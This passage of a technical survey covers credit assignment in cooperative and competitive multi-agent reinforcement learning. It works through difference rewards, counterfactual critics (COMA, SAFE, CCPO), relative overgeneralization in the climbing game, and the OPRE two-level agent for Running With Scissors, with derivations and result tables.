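Moghaddasi uses the name "simulator credit" for FLARE's version of the difference reward. At each step, the agents move, and the program applies its rules to accept or reject each request to suppress fire. It then simulates one step of the fire with all the accepted treatments. For each agent, it simulates the same step again without that agent's treatment, keeping everything else fixed, including the moves and the random draw for the fire's spread. The agent's credit is the burning that its treatment prevented, divided by the number of cells. An agent that wets the same cells as a teammate gets 0, like the redundant firefighter.

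Both runs need to use the same random draw. When Moghaddasi gave them independent draws, the credit's variance was 934 times larger and 47% of the values were negative, even though treating a cell can never increase burning in this simulator.

In the main experiment, Moghaddasi trained the team with multi-agent proximal policy optimization (MAPPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can move the policy. Only the reward differed between versions, while the algorithm, networks and amount of training stayed the same. A third group of agents received a local reward, calculated without replay, that counted the cells an agent treated that were burning or next to a burning cell. Each version was trained eight times with different random seeds, and the resulting policies were tested on the same 30 new fires.

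| Reward | Burn score, standard rules | Burn score, two rules changed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 26.6% | 21.2% |
| Local | 24.7% | 17.5% |
| Simulator credit | 20.9% | 11.3% |

Under the changed rules, ground crews had to carry and refill their water, and firelines could start from burned ground. Simulator credit beat both alternatives on all eight seeds under both the original and changed rules. The local reward also gave each agent individual feedback, so such feedback explains only part of the gain. The local reward rewards both agents when two treat the same cell, and it rewards work near the fire even when that work saves nothing in that step.

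Simulator credit counts an action's effects only one step ahead. A move earns nothing by itself, but MAPPO adds later rewards to each action's return, so a crew still gets credit for walking to a fire it then fights. A fireline gets no credit for the spread it blocks in later steps. Adding up one-step credits can also reward the wrong behavior. A fire that keeps burning leaves more burning to prevent, so an agent could in principle earn more by containing a fire for 50 steps than by putting it out in five. The lower burn scores suggest that this did little harm here, but it could matter in a task where agents have more control over how long a problem lasts.

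### A critic in place of the replay

Most environments can't return to a saved moment. StarCraft, the strategy game that Foerster and colleagues used, is one of them. Their method, counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), trains a critic Q(s, a) to predict the team's return from the state and the joint action, and then uses its predictions in place of extra simulations. Agent i's advantage is

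A(i) = Q(s, a) − sum over a′ of π(a′) × Q(s, a with agent i's action replaced by a′),

where π(a′) is the probability that the agent's own policy picks a′. The sum is the counterfactual baseline from the first section, and it takes the place of the default action. For a firefighter who acts half the time, with a partner who has acted, the advantage of acting is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if the fire needs both and 0 if one is enough.

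The critic takes the teammates' actions as input and returns one value for each of the agent's own actions. In FLARE it has 20 outputs, whereas a network with one output per joint action would need 20⁸, or about 26 billion.

In four StarCraft battles between small teams, COMA's average win rate was 4 to 10 percentage points higher than the same method's with an ordinary baseline. But nobody could replay the battles, so win rates were the only check on how well COMA assigned credit.

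In FLARE, agents trained on a COMA-style critic's credit finished with a burn score of 27.0%, slightly worse than the 26.6% for the shared reward, and did worse than agents trained on simulator credit on all eight seeds. Four of the eight policies had also stopped learning because their action scores had passed the limits at which the program clips them. Removing the limits let most of them keep learning, but the burn score was still 27.3%.

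Moghaddasi then tested four of the critics. From a saved moment, the program tried each of one agent's 20 possible actions 16 times, playing the episode to the end each time, and compared the measured credit with the critic's. The critics predicted the team's return well, explaining 91% to 95% of its variance, but the credit they assigned to single actions was 9 to 16 times too large. At earlier moments, with 64 replays per action, it was 20 to 42 times too large.

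A critic can predict returns well and still get credit wrong because credit is a small difference between large numbers. Suppose returns have a standard deviation of 10, mostly because of how the fire spreads, and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 1. The critic then explains 99% of the variance. But if one agent's choice changes the return by only 0.1, a typical error is ten times as large as the credit, and it cancels out only if it is the same for every action. The critic also learns only from the action the agent took at each moment. It estimates the values of the other 19 actions using data from other moments, and a good fit to the observed returns doesn't guarantee that those estimates are right.

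Oversized credit alone doesn't explain the poor training result, because MAPPO rescales advantages before using them, which would remove a uniform error in size. Ranking the actions wrongly would matter, but the replays were too noisy to show whether the critics did this, even with 256 replays per action for one critic. The critics ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, but so did untrained networks of the same design. This suggests that the critics had learned little about what each type of agent could contribute.

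Huang (2027), in *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control*, tries to keep the critic closer to actions it knows. The agents are cars that choose a steering angle between −45 and +45 degrees, so COMA's sum over all actions is impossible. Huang's method, SAFE, goes back to a single default action and draws it at random from the actions the agent has taken during training:

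A(i) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a with agent i's action replaced by a past action)

As the agent's driving becomes more consistent, so does the default action. SAFE outperformed COMA and several other methods in highway tasks with two to seven cars, and one past action worked better as a baseline than an average of several. Huang argues that sampling actions from the current policy would bias the gradient, but the proof that SAFE is unbiased requires only that the default not depend on the action being evaluated, and fresh samples can also meet that condition. The better argument for past actions is that the critic has been trained on them, though it may not have been trained on them in the current state alongside the teammates' current actions, which is the gap that FLARE exposed.

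### Accurate credit and the wrong joint action

Some teams would get stuck even with a perfect critic. The standard example is the climbing game, which *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced and *QSIM* (2026) still uses as a hard test. Two agents, A and B, each pick one of three actions, and both receive the reward shown in the table.

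| | b0 | b1 | b2 | A's average if B explores uniformly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| a1 | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.7 |
| a2 | 0 | 6 | 5 | +3.7 |
| B's average if A explores uniformly | −6.3 | −5.7 | +1.7 | |

The best joint action is (a0, b0), which earns 11. But early in training both agents still choose actions at random, so a0 is usually paired with the wrong action from B. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calculates that b0 then has the lowest average reward of B's three actions, and a0 the second lowest of A's. Researchers call this relative overgeneralization. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes it as agents undervaluing an action because it earns low rewards when their partners don't match it.

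Claus and Boutilier's learners began with (a2, b2), which earns 5, because those actions have the highest average rewards. Once A was mostly playing a2, B found that b1 earned 6 and switched to it, after which A found that a1 earned 7. They stayed at (a1, b1) because it is a Nash equilibrium. If B split its other choices equally between b1 and b2, it would have to play b0 more than 65% of the time for a0 to become A's best choice.

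Counterfactual credit doesn't change this. Suppose both agents choose uniformly and a perfect COMA critic judges a0:

| B plays | Reward for a0 | Baseline | Advantage of a0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b0 | 11 | −6.3 | +17.3 |
| b1 | −30 | −5.7 | −24.3 |
| b2 | 0 | +1.7 | −1.7 |

Each advantage is correct for the action B took. When the agents hit on (a0, b0), A's advantage is large and positive. But B's three actions are equally likely, and across them the advantage of a0 averages −2.9 while that of a2 averages +7.1, so training moves A away from a0. COMA's baseline, like any valid baseline, leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Foerster and colleagues prove only that the method reaches a local optimum under standard assumptions, and (a1, b1) is a local optimum in the climbing game. An exact difference reward has the same limitation. When B is playing b1, replacing a1 with a0 turns 7 into −30,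 so the credit correctly favors a1. Both agents would have to switch together to get from (a1, b1) to (a0, b0), but the counterfactual changes only one agent's action.

Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that learned a value for every joint action. These agents could learn that (a0, b0) was worth 11, but they weighted that value by how often their partner had played b0, and did little better than agents that ignored each other.

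One remedy is to judge an action optimistically, by how well it could turn out if the partner cooperated. By that standard, a0 is worth 11, a1 is worth 7 and a2 is worth 6. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) adapts the idea to MAPPO by shrinking or removing negative advantages. With the negative values in the table above set to zero, a0 averages +5.8 instead of −2.9. In climbing games of 25 rounds, the optimistic version earned 275, or 11 per round, while the other methods tested earned 150 to 175.

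Optimism can fail when there are several equally good ways to cooperate. Claus and Boutilier tested it in a game where (a0, b0) and (a2, b2) each earn 10, but mixing the pairs, as in (a0, b2), earns −10. Optimistic agents kept mismatching because a0 and a2 looked equally good to them. They did better when they also considered their partner's past actions.

### Fewer useful updates in larger teams

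The first section's finding about correct learning steps in larger teams comes from Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, and its assumptions are narrow. Each of N agents picks 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the team earns 1 only if all of them pick 1. The agents update after a single round, with no baseline. The update then points in the right direction with probability 0.5^N, which is 25% for two agents and about 0.1% for ten. (The formal statement pays the team whenever all the agents agree, but the proof uses the version given here. If any agreement paid, the true gradient at the starting point would be zero and there would be no right direction.)

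In the other 99.9% of rounds, the reward is 0, so the update is also 0 and the ten agents learn nothing. The result therefore reflects how rarely a large team succeeds by chance.

An exact COMA critic would help a little. If nine agents pick 1 and the tenth picks 0, the critic attributes the lost reward to the tenth, and only that agent changes its policy. Useful updates now come from N + 1 of the 2^N possible outcomes, which for ten agents raises the chance of a useful update from 0.1% to 1.1%. As the team grows, that chance still shrinks almost as fast as it would without the critic.

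Lowe and colleagues addressed the problem by giving each agent a critic that receives every agent's actions during training. In a task where one agent names a landmark and another has to find it, the pair reached the target 84% of the time, compared with 32% when each critic received only its own agent's information.

### Removing a language model from a team

Teams of language models face the same problem when the only reward is whether the final answer is correct. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, study a team of two. A Thinker writes out some reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. Their method, CCPO, also asks the Solver to answer without the Thinker's help, and bases the Thinker's reward on the difference:

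credit for the Thinker = (team's result) − (Solver's result alone)

The Thinker earns 0 if the Solver would have been right without the Thinker's help, and negative credit if the Thinker's reasoning turned a right answer into a wrong one. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so the Solver's reward instead combines the team's result with its solo result.

The researchers trained four small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems and compared CCPO to a shared reward. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two of the five tests.

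| Model | MATH500, shared | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared | AMC23, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

The gains on MATH500 are consistent but small. With 500 questions, chance gives each score a standard error of about two points, and each figure comes from a single training run. AMC23 has only 40 questions, so its larger swings are also weak evidence. With a different training algorithm, CCPO lowered one model's MATH500 score from 87.0% to 84.4%. CCPO also uses more computation than a shared reward because it has to generate and check the solo answers.

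There is also reason to expect only modest gains from the subtraction itself. GRPO, the algorithm behind the table, samples several attempts at each problem and compares each with the group's average. The Solver's solo result doesn't depend on what the Thinker has just written, so it can't show which of the Thinker's attempts was better. After GRPO subtracts the average, the solo results add some noise but leave the Thinker's expected signal unchanged. Any real advantage would have to come from how CCPO reshapes and rescales the credit, or from the Solver's separate reward.

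*LangMARL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2026) replaces the numerical credit with written feedback. One language model reads the record of a whole episode and describes how each agent helped or hurt, and other models use this description to rewrite the agents' instructions. In a simulated kitchen where two agents cook together, LangMARL scored higher than seven other prompting methods in all five layouts. In the layout that forces the agents to cooperate, it scored 149 and the next best method scored 139.

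A written record may not contain enough information to assign credit, however good the critic. *From Reasoning to Agentic* proves this with a simple case. Suppose an agent uses a tool exactly when some hidden condition holds, and every episode succeeds. Perhaps using the tool helps, because the agent would have failed without it when the condition held. Or perhaps it does harm on average, because using it at any other time would have caused a failure. Both possibilities produce identical records, so telling them apart requires going back to the same state and trying the other action, as FLARE does. For language models, that can mean restoring files, web pages and other parts of the environment as well as the conversation.

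## Running With Scissors: one reward for a choice and its execution

The firefighters could not tell from their shared reward who had earned it. In Running With Scissors, the two players have opposite rewards, and the harder question is which part of an agent's own play was at fault. The game is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which playing rock takes many steps. Beattie, Köppe and colleagues (2020) note in *DeepMind Lab2D* that agents must decide how to play rock as well as whether to play it. An agent can choose the wrong strategy or carry out the right one badly, and either way it gets a single reward at the end of the episode. Vezhnevets, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced the game in *OPtions as REsponses*, along with a two-level agent built to play it, which the next section covers.

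### The map, the inventories and the payoff

Two players start at random positions on a grid of 13 by 21 cells. Each sees only a 4-by-4 area around itself, about 6% of the map. Thirty-six tiles hold a rock, a paper or scissors. Half of these tiles keep the same resource in every episode, and the other half get a random one. When a player steps onto a tile, the resource moves from the map to the player's inventory. Each inventory starts with one of each resource, and neither player can see the other's.

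To end the game, a player tags its opponent with a special action that covers a 3-by-3 area in front of it. If the opponent is inside that area, the episode stops and the game compares the two inventories. It makes no difference who tagged whom. If nobody manages a tag, the episode ends after 500 steps. The agent's reward is

r = v × M × w,

where v is the agent's inventory and w the opponent's, both scaled, and M is the payoff table for rock-paper-scissors multiplied by 100. The opponent gets −r. Players earn nothing before the end, and they have to discover all these rules by trial and error.

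Vezhnevets and colleagues don't specify how they scale the inventories. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) explains that later versions of the game divide each inventory by its sum, and the calculations below do the same. An agent with six rocks among eight items then scores like someone who plays rock three-quarters of the time. Dividing by the length of the inventory vector instead would make the rewards larger without changing their signs.

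An agent cannot see its opponent's inventory, but it can scout for clues. *NeuPL* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2022) gives the examples that missing rocks suggest the opponent is collecting rock, and that an opponent that runs past scissors may not want them. The clearest evidence comes from tiles that always start with the same resource, because a gap there shows exactly which resource is gone, while an empty random tile could have held any of the three.

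Vezhnevets and colleagues also built a five-player version, RPS Arena, on a map twice as wide. In this version, resources grow back, and play continues after a tag, which resets the inventories of the two players involved.

### Five rocks or ten

Take an agent that has added five rocks to its starting inventory and an opponent that has added five papers. In the order rock, paper, scissors, the agent holds (6, 1, 1) and the opponent (1, 6, 1). Each inventory adds up to 8, so the agent's reward is

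100 × [6 × (1 − 6) + 1 × (1 − 1) + 1 × (6 − 1)] / (8 × 8) = 100 × (−25/64) ≈ −39.

The first term compares the agent's rocks with the opponent's scissors, which rock beats, and the opponent's papers, which beat rock. The other two terms do the same for the agent's paper and scissors. If the opponent had added five scissors instead, the reward would be +39.

Now let the agent collect rock more thoroughly and add ten. Its inventory becomes (11, 1, 1), and it loses 48 to the paper collector or wins 48 from the scissors collector. A clumsier agent, which adds five rocks but also steps on two papers along the way, shows the opposite effect:

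| Agent adds | Against five papers | Against five scissors | Against five rocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five rocks | −39.1 | +39.1 | 0 |
| Ten rocks | −48.1 | +48.1 | 0 |
| Five rocks and two papers | −31.3 | +18.8 | +12.5 |

The clumsy agent does best against the paper collector, and the thorough one does worst. An agent that learned only from those games would learn to be bad at collecting rock.

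Every row of the table sums to zero because the three opponents' inventories average out to equal shares of each resource, and an inventory with equal shares ties with any other. An agent that ignores its opponent therefore averages 0 against an even mix of the three, however well or badly it collects. Collecting ten rocks instead of five only makes its rewards vary more.

For players that add just one type of resource, the reward has a simple form. An agent that adds n rocks has the same scaled inventory as a mixture of equal shares, with weight 3/(n + 3), and pure rock, with weight n/(n + 3). Equal shares tie with everything, so only the second part counts. Call c = n/(n + 3) the agent's commitment and k the opponent's. Then

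r = 100 × c × k × m,

where m is +1 if the agent's strategy beats the opponent's, −1 if it loses and 0 if they match. Five resources give a commitment of 0.625 and ten give 0.769. The choice of strategy determines the sign of the reward, and the agent's execution affects only its size.

This also shows why scouting is worth the time. Suppose an agent that scouts can add only three of the right resource before the game ends. Its commitment is 0.5, and it earns about +31 against an opponent that has collected five of any one resource. An agent that adds five of one resource without scouting averages 0.

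Scouting also makes many kinds of feint possible, as Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. A player could take two rocks as bait, wait for its opponent to go after paper, and then collect five scissors. Against five papers it would earn a reward of 19 instead of 39, because the two rocks stay in its inventory.

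### One gradient for two mistakes

A flat policy has no separate level for choosing a strategy. After an episode, REINFORCE moves the policy's weights θ in the direction

g = (R − V) × sum over t of ∇ ln π(a_t | h_t).

Here R is the final reward, V is a baseline, and h_t is everything the agent has observed up to step t. The term ∇ ln π(a_t | h_t) is the change in the weights that would make the action a_t more likely after h_t.

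Because the only reward comes at the end, the update weights every action in the episode by the same R − V (ignoring discounting and assuming V is fixed). After a loss to paper with V = 0, that weight is −39 for the turn towards the rocks, for each step that picked one up and for the final tag. The turn was a mistake against this opponent, but the update discourages the collecting just as strongly, even if it was excellent.

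The conflict is easy to see in a policy with a single weight, x, the probability that an agent picks up each of ten rocks it passes. At x = 0.5 it picks up about five, and at x = 1 it picks up all ten. Learning not to choose rock here means lowering x, while learning to collect rock better means raising it. Picking up ten rocks instead of five changes the reward by −9 against the paper collector and by +9 against the scissors collector, so x goes down after games against the paper collector and up after games against the scissors collector. A real network has many more weights, but a step towards a nearby rock looks much the same whoever the opponent is, so the two corrections still largely change the same weights.

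The general formula has the same structure. Sort a flat policy's episodes by the resource z that the agent collected. Let p(z) be the share of episodes in which it collects z, and c(z) its average commitment when it does. Against opponents that all collect b with commitment k, ignoring mixed inventories, the agent's average reward is

J(b) = 100 × k × sum over z of p(z) × c(z) × m(z, b).

By the product rule, the gradient is

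∇J(b) = 100 × k × sum over z of m(z, b) × [c(z) × ∇p(z) + p(z) × ∇c(z)].

The first term in the brackets changes how often the agent collects z, and the second changes how well it does so. In a flat policy, both terms are gradients with respect to the same weights θ and have the same multiplier, m(z, b). For rock against paper the multiplier is −1, so training makes the agent collect rock less often and less well. Against scissors it is +1, and training has the opposite effect. Over an even mix of all three opponents, the multipliers for each z add up to zero, and the whole gradient is zero.

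### Letting the choice depend on the opponent

Now suppose that scouting always reveals what the opponent is collecting. The agent can then use a different probability p(z | b) for each opponent b, while its skill at collecting a resource stays the same against all of them. With the three opponents equally common, its average reward changes at these rates:

- for p(rock | paper): −(100 × k / 3) × c(rock);
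- for p(rock | scissors): +(100 × k / 3) × c(rock);
- for c(rock): (100 × k / 3) × [p(rock | scissors) − p(rock | paper)].

(The first two assume that the extra probability comes from the strategy that would have drawn.)

The correction "do not choose rock here" now has a place of its own, p(rock | paper), and making it leaves p(rock | scissors) alone. Rock-collecting skill no longer gets a signal that averages to zero, provided the agent chooses rock more often against scissors than against paper. The table shows the average gain per episode from adding ten rocks instead of five, against opponents that add five of their own resource:

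| Chance of rock against scissors | Chance of rock against paper | Average gain from better collecting |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | −0.9 |
| 33% | 33% | 0 |
| 50% | 20% | +0.9 |
| 100% | 0% | +3.0 |

Choosing well and collecting well therefore depend on each other for a learning signal. A beginner can do neither. Its inventory stays close to (1, 1, 1), so even the right choice earns little. Its choices also don't yet depend on the opponent, so collecting better earns nothing on average. Learning can stall at this point even though a much better policy exists.

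Petran and Edelkamp (2026), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, ran into a similar difficulty in a game where two players with limited vision compete for food. They used a second network to produce a heatmap of where the opponent was probably heading, and gave it to their agent's network as an extra input. When both networks started from scratch, the early heatmaps were no better than noise, so the agent's network learned to ignore them and rarely began using them once the predictions improved. They solved this by first training the predictor on recorded games between hand-coded players.

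A policy could also learn a separate collecting skill for each opponent, with one c(rock) against paper and another against scissors. The agent could then get worse at collecting rock against paper without affecting its games against scissors. But practice against one opponent would no longer help against another, so the agent would have to learn the same walk across the map several times. Sharing the skill avoids this, but only if a low reward caused by a bad choice doesn't also weaken the skill.

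### Can a flat agent tell the two mistakes apart?

Vezhnevets and colleagues claim that flat agents cannot separate the signal about their choice of strategy from the signal about its execution, and are likely to cycle between strategies. They argue that an agent that plays rock against paper should change its decision to play rock, not make its way of playing rock more like scissors. They do not prove the claim, and its two parts need separate treatment.

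Taken as a limit on what a flat policy can do, the first part is wrong. Suppose a two-level policy picks strategy z with probability p(z | h) after observing h, and then takes action a with probability η(a | h, z). The overall probability of the action is

π(a | h) = sum over z of p(z | h) × η(a | h, z).

This depends only on h and a, so it is a flat policy. A large enough network with memory can represent it, including the strategy "look for missing resources, then collect whatever beats them". The flat agents in the 2020 experiments had memory because they used a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. Without memory, an agent with a 4-by-4 view would forget the missing rocks as soon as it walked away.

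A good critic can also do part of the separating during training. Suppose the agent has already added five rocks, and the critic sees both inventories. Against five papers it predicts −39, and against five scissors +39. If the game ends right after the next pickup, that pickup has these advantages:

| Next resource | Opponent has added five papers | Opponent has added five scissors |
|---|---|---|
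| Rock | −2.6 | +2.6 |
| Paper | +4.3 | −11.3 |
| Scissors | +11.3 | −4.3 |

The −39 no longer counts against everything the agent does after its bad choice. The critic's prediction already accounts for that choice, so later actions gain or lose credit only for how they change the expected reward. The agent can even learn to recover, since collecting five scissors would bring the game against paper back to a draw.

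But the sign of each advantage still depends on the opponent. This is the interaction term from the first section, which no baseline of this kind can remove. Against an opponent playing paper, the best next pickup for an agent with an inventory full of rocks is scissors, so training does push the agent's rock play towards scissors, as Vezhnevets and colleagues feared. That correction is right in that game. It does harm only if the policy also picks up scissors when its opponent is collecting them, because it fails to tell the two situations apart. The first such pickup lowers its reward by 4.3. The critic receives the opponent's inventory during training, but the policy has to distinguish the situations from what the agent has scouted.

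The second part of the claim, about cycling, rests on Balduzzi and colleagues' argument about self-play in cyclic games, which doesn't depend on whether a policy has one level or two. A two-level agent would have the same incentive to cycle as the learners in plain rock-paper-scissors, though a flat agent may have to relearn how to collect rock in each cycle.

In Running With Scissors, a player can also escape the simplest cycle by scouting its opponent's choice and countering it. This policy beats all three single-resource strategies, which no fixed choice can do in the ordinary game. Liu and colleagues saw agents learn such a policy in training, although a deceptive policy that counters it then emerged.

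### Evidence from trained agents

If the difficulty lies in learning, flat agents should succeed when the learning problem is easy enough, and experiments with fixed opponents mostly support this. Beattie and colleagues trained a flat policy-gradient agent with a critic against frozen opponents that each favoured one resource, and it learned the right counter. In a harder test, the flat agents of Vezhnevets and colleagues learned to beat a fixed set of rock, paper and scissors collectors without being told which one they faced. Giving the critic information from the opponent's side did not improve results in that test.

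Agapiou and colleagues found the opposite in a longer version of the game, where players return after each tag with fresh inventories and often meet more than 50 times in an episode. They trained a flat actor-critic for a billion steps directly on each set of test opponents. In five of the test scenarios, it did no better than random actions. One used only opponents that stuck to a single resource. Another used an opponent that always countered the agent's previous choice, so the agent had to rotate deliberately through the three strategies.

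The two-level agent did well in the same five scenarios, so they were learnable. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the second level, because that agent's critic also received the opponent's observations during training and the flat agent's critic did not. The flat actor-critic had the highest average score of the agents tested across the suite of more than 50 games, so the flat design was not weak in general.

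In *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Moreno, Hughes and colleagues (2021) improved a flat agent without adding a level for strategies. Their agent had two recurrent networks. One learned from rewards, and the other learned to predict how many rocks, papers and scissors the opponent had collected, using the true counts as targets during training. The policy could use both outputs. The comparison agent had the same structure, but both its networks learned from rewards alone, so it could use more of its weights for choosing actions.

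Each type of agent trained in a group with three agents that favoured one resource each and three that pursued only the game's reward. Over six runs, the agents that predicted inventories clearly earned more. A third type, which predicted the opponent's actions and observations instead, did poorly. Predicting the opponent's behaviour in general was evidently less useful than predicting the few quantities that decide the reward.

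The extra training signal taught the agent about its opponent but never labelled an action as a bad choice or bad execution. By the calculation above, that can be enough, because once the choice depends on the opponent, better collecting starts to earn more reward. The food game of Petran and Edelkamp gives similar evidence. Without the heatmap, some training runs failed in three of the four setups where the agent learned from one step at a time, while agents with the heatmap never collapsed. On the map with densely placed food, the stabilising benefit remained when the heatmap was blanked out after training, so information about the opponent had helped the agent learn even though the agent no longer needed it to play. But this game has no rock-paper-scissors cycle, so it can't show whether such information would stop an agent from circling.

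Moreno and colleagues measured success only against the agents in the training group. Vezhnevets and colleagues gave their own flat agent a similar task, predicting the opponent's inventory, and tested it on opponents it had not trained with. It did much worse against them than the two-level agent did.

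## OPRE: separate training signals for choosing and executing

OPRE, short for "options as responses", is the two-level agent that Vezhnevets and colleagues built for Running With Scissors. The upper level chooses a response to the opponent and the lower level carries it out. Two-level agents existed before 2020, but OPRE added a training signal for the upper level that doesn't depend on winning. After a game, the training program uses what the opponent saw and held to work out which response would have been appropriate.

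An option is a lower-level policy that carries out one strategy when a higher level selects it. Options are usually hard to learn because choosing well is easy only once the options are good, and good options are easy to extract only from a policy that already plays well. An untrained agent has neither. Running With Scissors has the same circular problem, as described in the last section, because getting better at collecting resources earns nothing on average until the agent's choice of resource depends on the opponent. OPRE avoids this problem by tying its options to the opponent's hidden information, which exists before the agent has learned anything.

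### One set of categories for values and options

Let x be everything the agent has observed so far, and x′ what the opponent observes, including its own inventory. OPRE sorts opponents into 16 numbered categories, with one option for each. A network called q reads the concealed information and gives each category z a probability, q(z | x′). The critic then predicts the agent's return as

V(x, x′) = sum over z of q(z | x′) × C(x, z),

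where C(x, z) is the return to expect after observing x if the opponent belongs to category z.

OPRE learns the categories during training by reducing the error in the predicted return. For example, an agent that has added five rocks might be equally likely to face an opponent with five papers or one with five scissors, so its reward is −39 or +39. If both opponents fall into one category, the best prediction is 0, which is off by 39 every time, but with two categories the prediction can be exact. Distinguishing details that don't affect the return doesn't reduce the error, so q tends to ignore them.

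The same probabilities also mix the options:

π(a | x, x′) = sum over z of q(z | x′) × η(a | x, z),

where η(a | x, z) is the probability that the option for category z takes action a. If q identifies the opponent as a paper collector, π follows the option for paper collectors, which should learn to collect scissors.

The agent cannot use π in a game because it cannot see x′. It plays a second policy instead:

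μ(a | x) = sum over z of p(z | x) × η(a | x, z).

Here p is another network, which estimates the category from the agent's own observations. The two policies use the same options and differ only in how they weight them. Vezhnevets and colleagues call π the target policy and μ the behaviour policy.

Only the program that updates the networks receives x′, and the programs that play the games run μ without it. The researchers compare this to an athlete studying a replay after a match. COMA, described in the firefighting section, also trained with information its agents lacked during play.

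### What trains each part

| Part | Role | Training signal |
|---|---|---|
| C(x, z) | Predicts the return for each category | Error in the predicted return |
| q(z \| x′) | Sorts opponents using concealed information | Error in the predicted return, plus the match with p |
| p(z \| x) | Estimates the category during play | The match with q |
| η(a \| x, z) | Carries out a strategy | Policy gradient of π |

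The match between q and p is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used earlier to measure distance from uniform play:

KL(q‖p) = sum over z of q(z | x′) × ln [ q(z | x′) / p(z | x) ].

The KL divergence between q and p is zero when the two agree. If p turns one score per category into probabilities with a softmax, a training step changes each score in proportion to q(z | x′) − p(z | x). This expression does not include the reward, so the upper level learns like a classifier trained on labelled examples, with a label at every step whether the agent won or lost. With REINFORCE, the only training signal for the choice would be one number at the end of the game.

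The same term also pulls q towards p. This discourages q from drawing distinctions that the agent has no way of noticing during play.

The options learn from the policy gradient of π, but μ generates the games. V-trace, from the large-scale training system IMPALA, corrects for the mismatch. It multiplies the update for each action by the ratio π(a | x, x′) / μ(a | x), usually capped at 1, so an action that μ takes often but π would rarely take has little effect.

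Vezhnevets and colleagues also stop the policy gradient from changing q. Otherwise, losing a game could change q so that it assigned the same opponent to a different category. The categories would then shift to fit the options while the options were still being trained to fit the categories, and the circular problem would return.

The last group of terms encourages q to stay steady within an episode, so that an option has time to carry out a strategy, and to vary across episodes, so that q doesn't put every opponent in the same category. These terms also encourage π to vary its actions so that exploration continues.

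### Rock meets paper

Suppose OPRE had only three categories and the agent wrongly took a paper collector for a scissors collector. It turns towards the rocks and later loses. The probabilities at the moment of the turn might be:

| Category of opponent | What the option collects | Chance that the option turns towards the rocks | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors collector | Rock | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
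| Paper collector | Scissors | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Rock collector | Paper | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Under the behaviour policy μ, the agent turns towards the rocks with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.815. Under the target policy π, it does so with probability 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.067. The ratio of π to μ is 0.08, so V-trace reduces the update for this action to 8% of its full size.

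The three options then share what is left. As long as the ratio is below the cap, the weight of an action in the update for option z is

q(z | x′) × η(a | x, z) / μ(a | x).

For the rock option, the weight is 0.02 × 0.9 / 0.815 ≈ 0.02. In a flat policy, it would be 1. The next table compares this game with one in which the opponent does collect scissors and q gives that category 0.96.

| | Opponent collects paper | Opponent collects scissors |
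|---|---|---|
| Weight of the turn in the rock option's update | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Change in p's score for "scissors collector" | −0.88 | +0.06 |
| Change in p's score for "paper collector" | +0.91 | −0.03 |

(The changes in score are before multiplying by the learning rate.)

Losing to a paper collector therefore corrects the choice of option but barely changes the rock option itself. The rock option learns almost entirely from games against scissors collectors, where collecting rock more thoroughly always raises the reward. If the agent correctly chooses rock but wanders and picks up paper, p hardly changes and nearly all of the correction goes to the rock option.

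Vezhnevets and colleagues attribute this separation to V-trace. They argue that when q is far from p, V-trace reduces the options' gradient to zero, which leaves the match between p and q as the only signal. But that works only after the options have learned to act differently. At the start of training they all act alike, so π equals μ and the ratio is 1 however much q and p differ. The weight for each option is then q(z | x′). When the agent loses to a paper collector, 96% of the weight goes to the option for playing against paper collectors, which learns to avoid the rocks, and 2% goes to the option for scissors collectors. So weighting by q directs the update to the right option even before V-trace has any effect.

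The separation is incomplete because the 16 options are small networks on top of shared layers. An update to one option can change those layers and so affect the other options.

### When p cannot match q

The agent often cannot tell which opponent it faces, so training makes p(z | x) the average of q over all the opponents that fit what the agent has seen. This average is a reasonable estimate, but it can be a poor way to choose z.

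Suppose scouting suggests a 60% chance that the opponent collects paper, with 20% each for rock and scissors. If p copies these probabilities, the agent plays scissors 60% of the time, paper 20% and rock 20%. With a win worth 1 and a loss −1, its average reward is

0.6 × (0.6 − 0.2) + 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.6) + 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.2) = 0.16.

Always playing scissors would earn 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.40. Rewards don't directly train p, so nothing pushes the agent towards this better choice. The calculation also overstates the agent's performance, because it assumes that the agent sticks to one option for the whole game. In practice μ mixes the options at every step, which could leave the agent with a mixed inventory.

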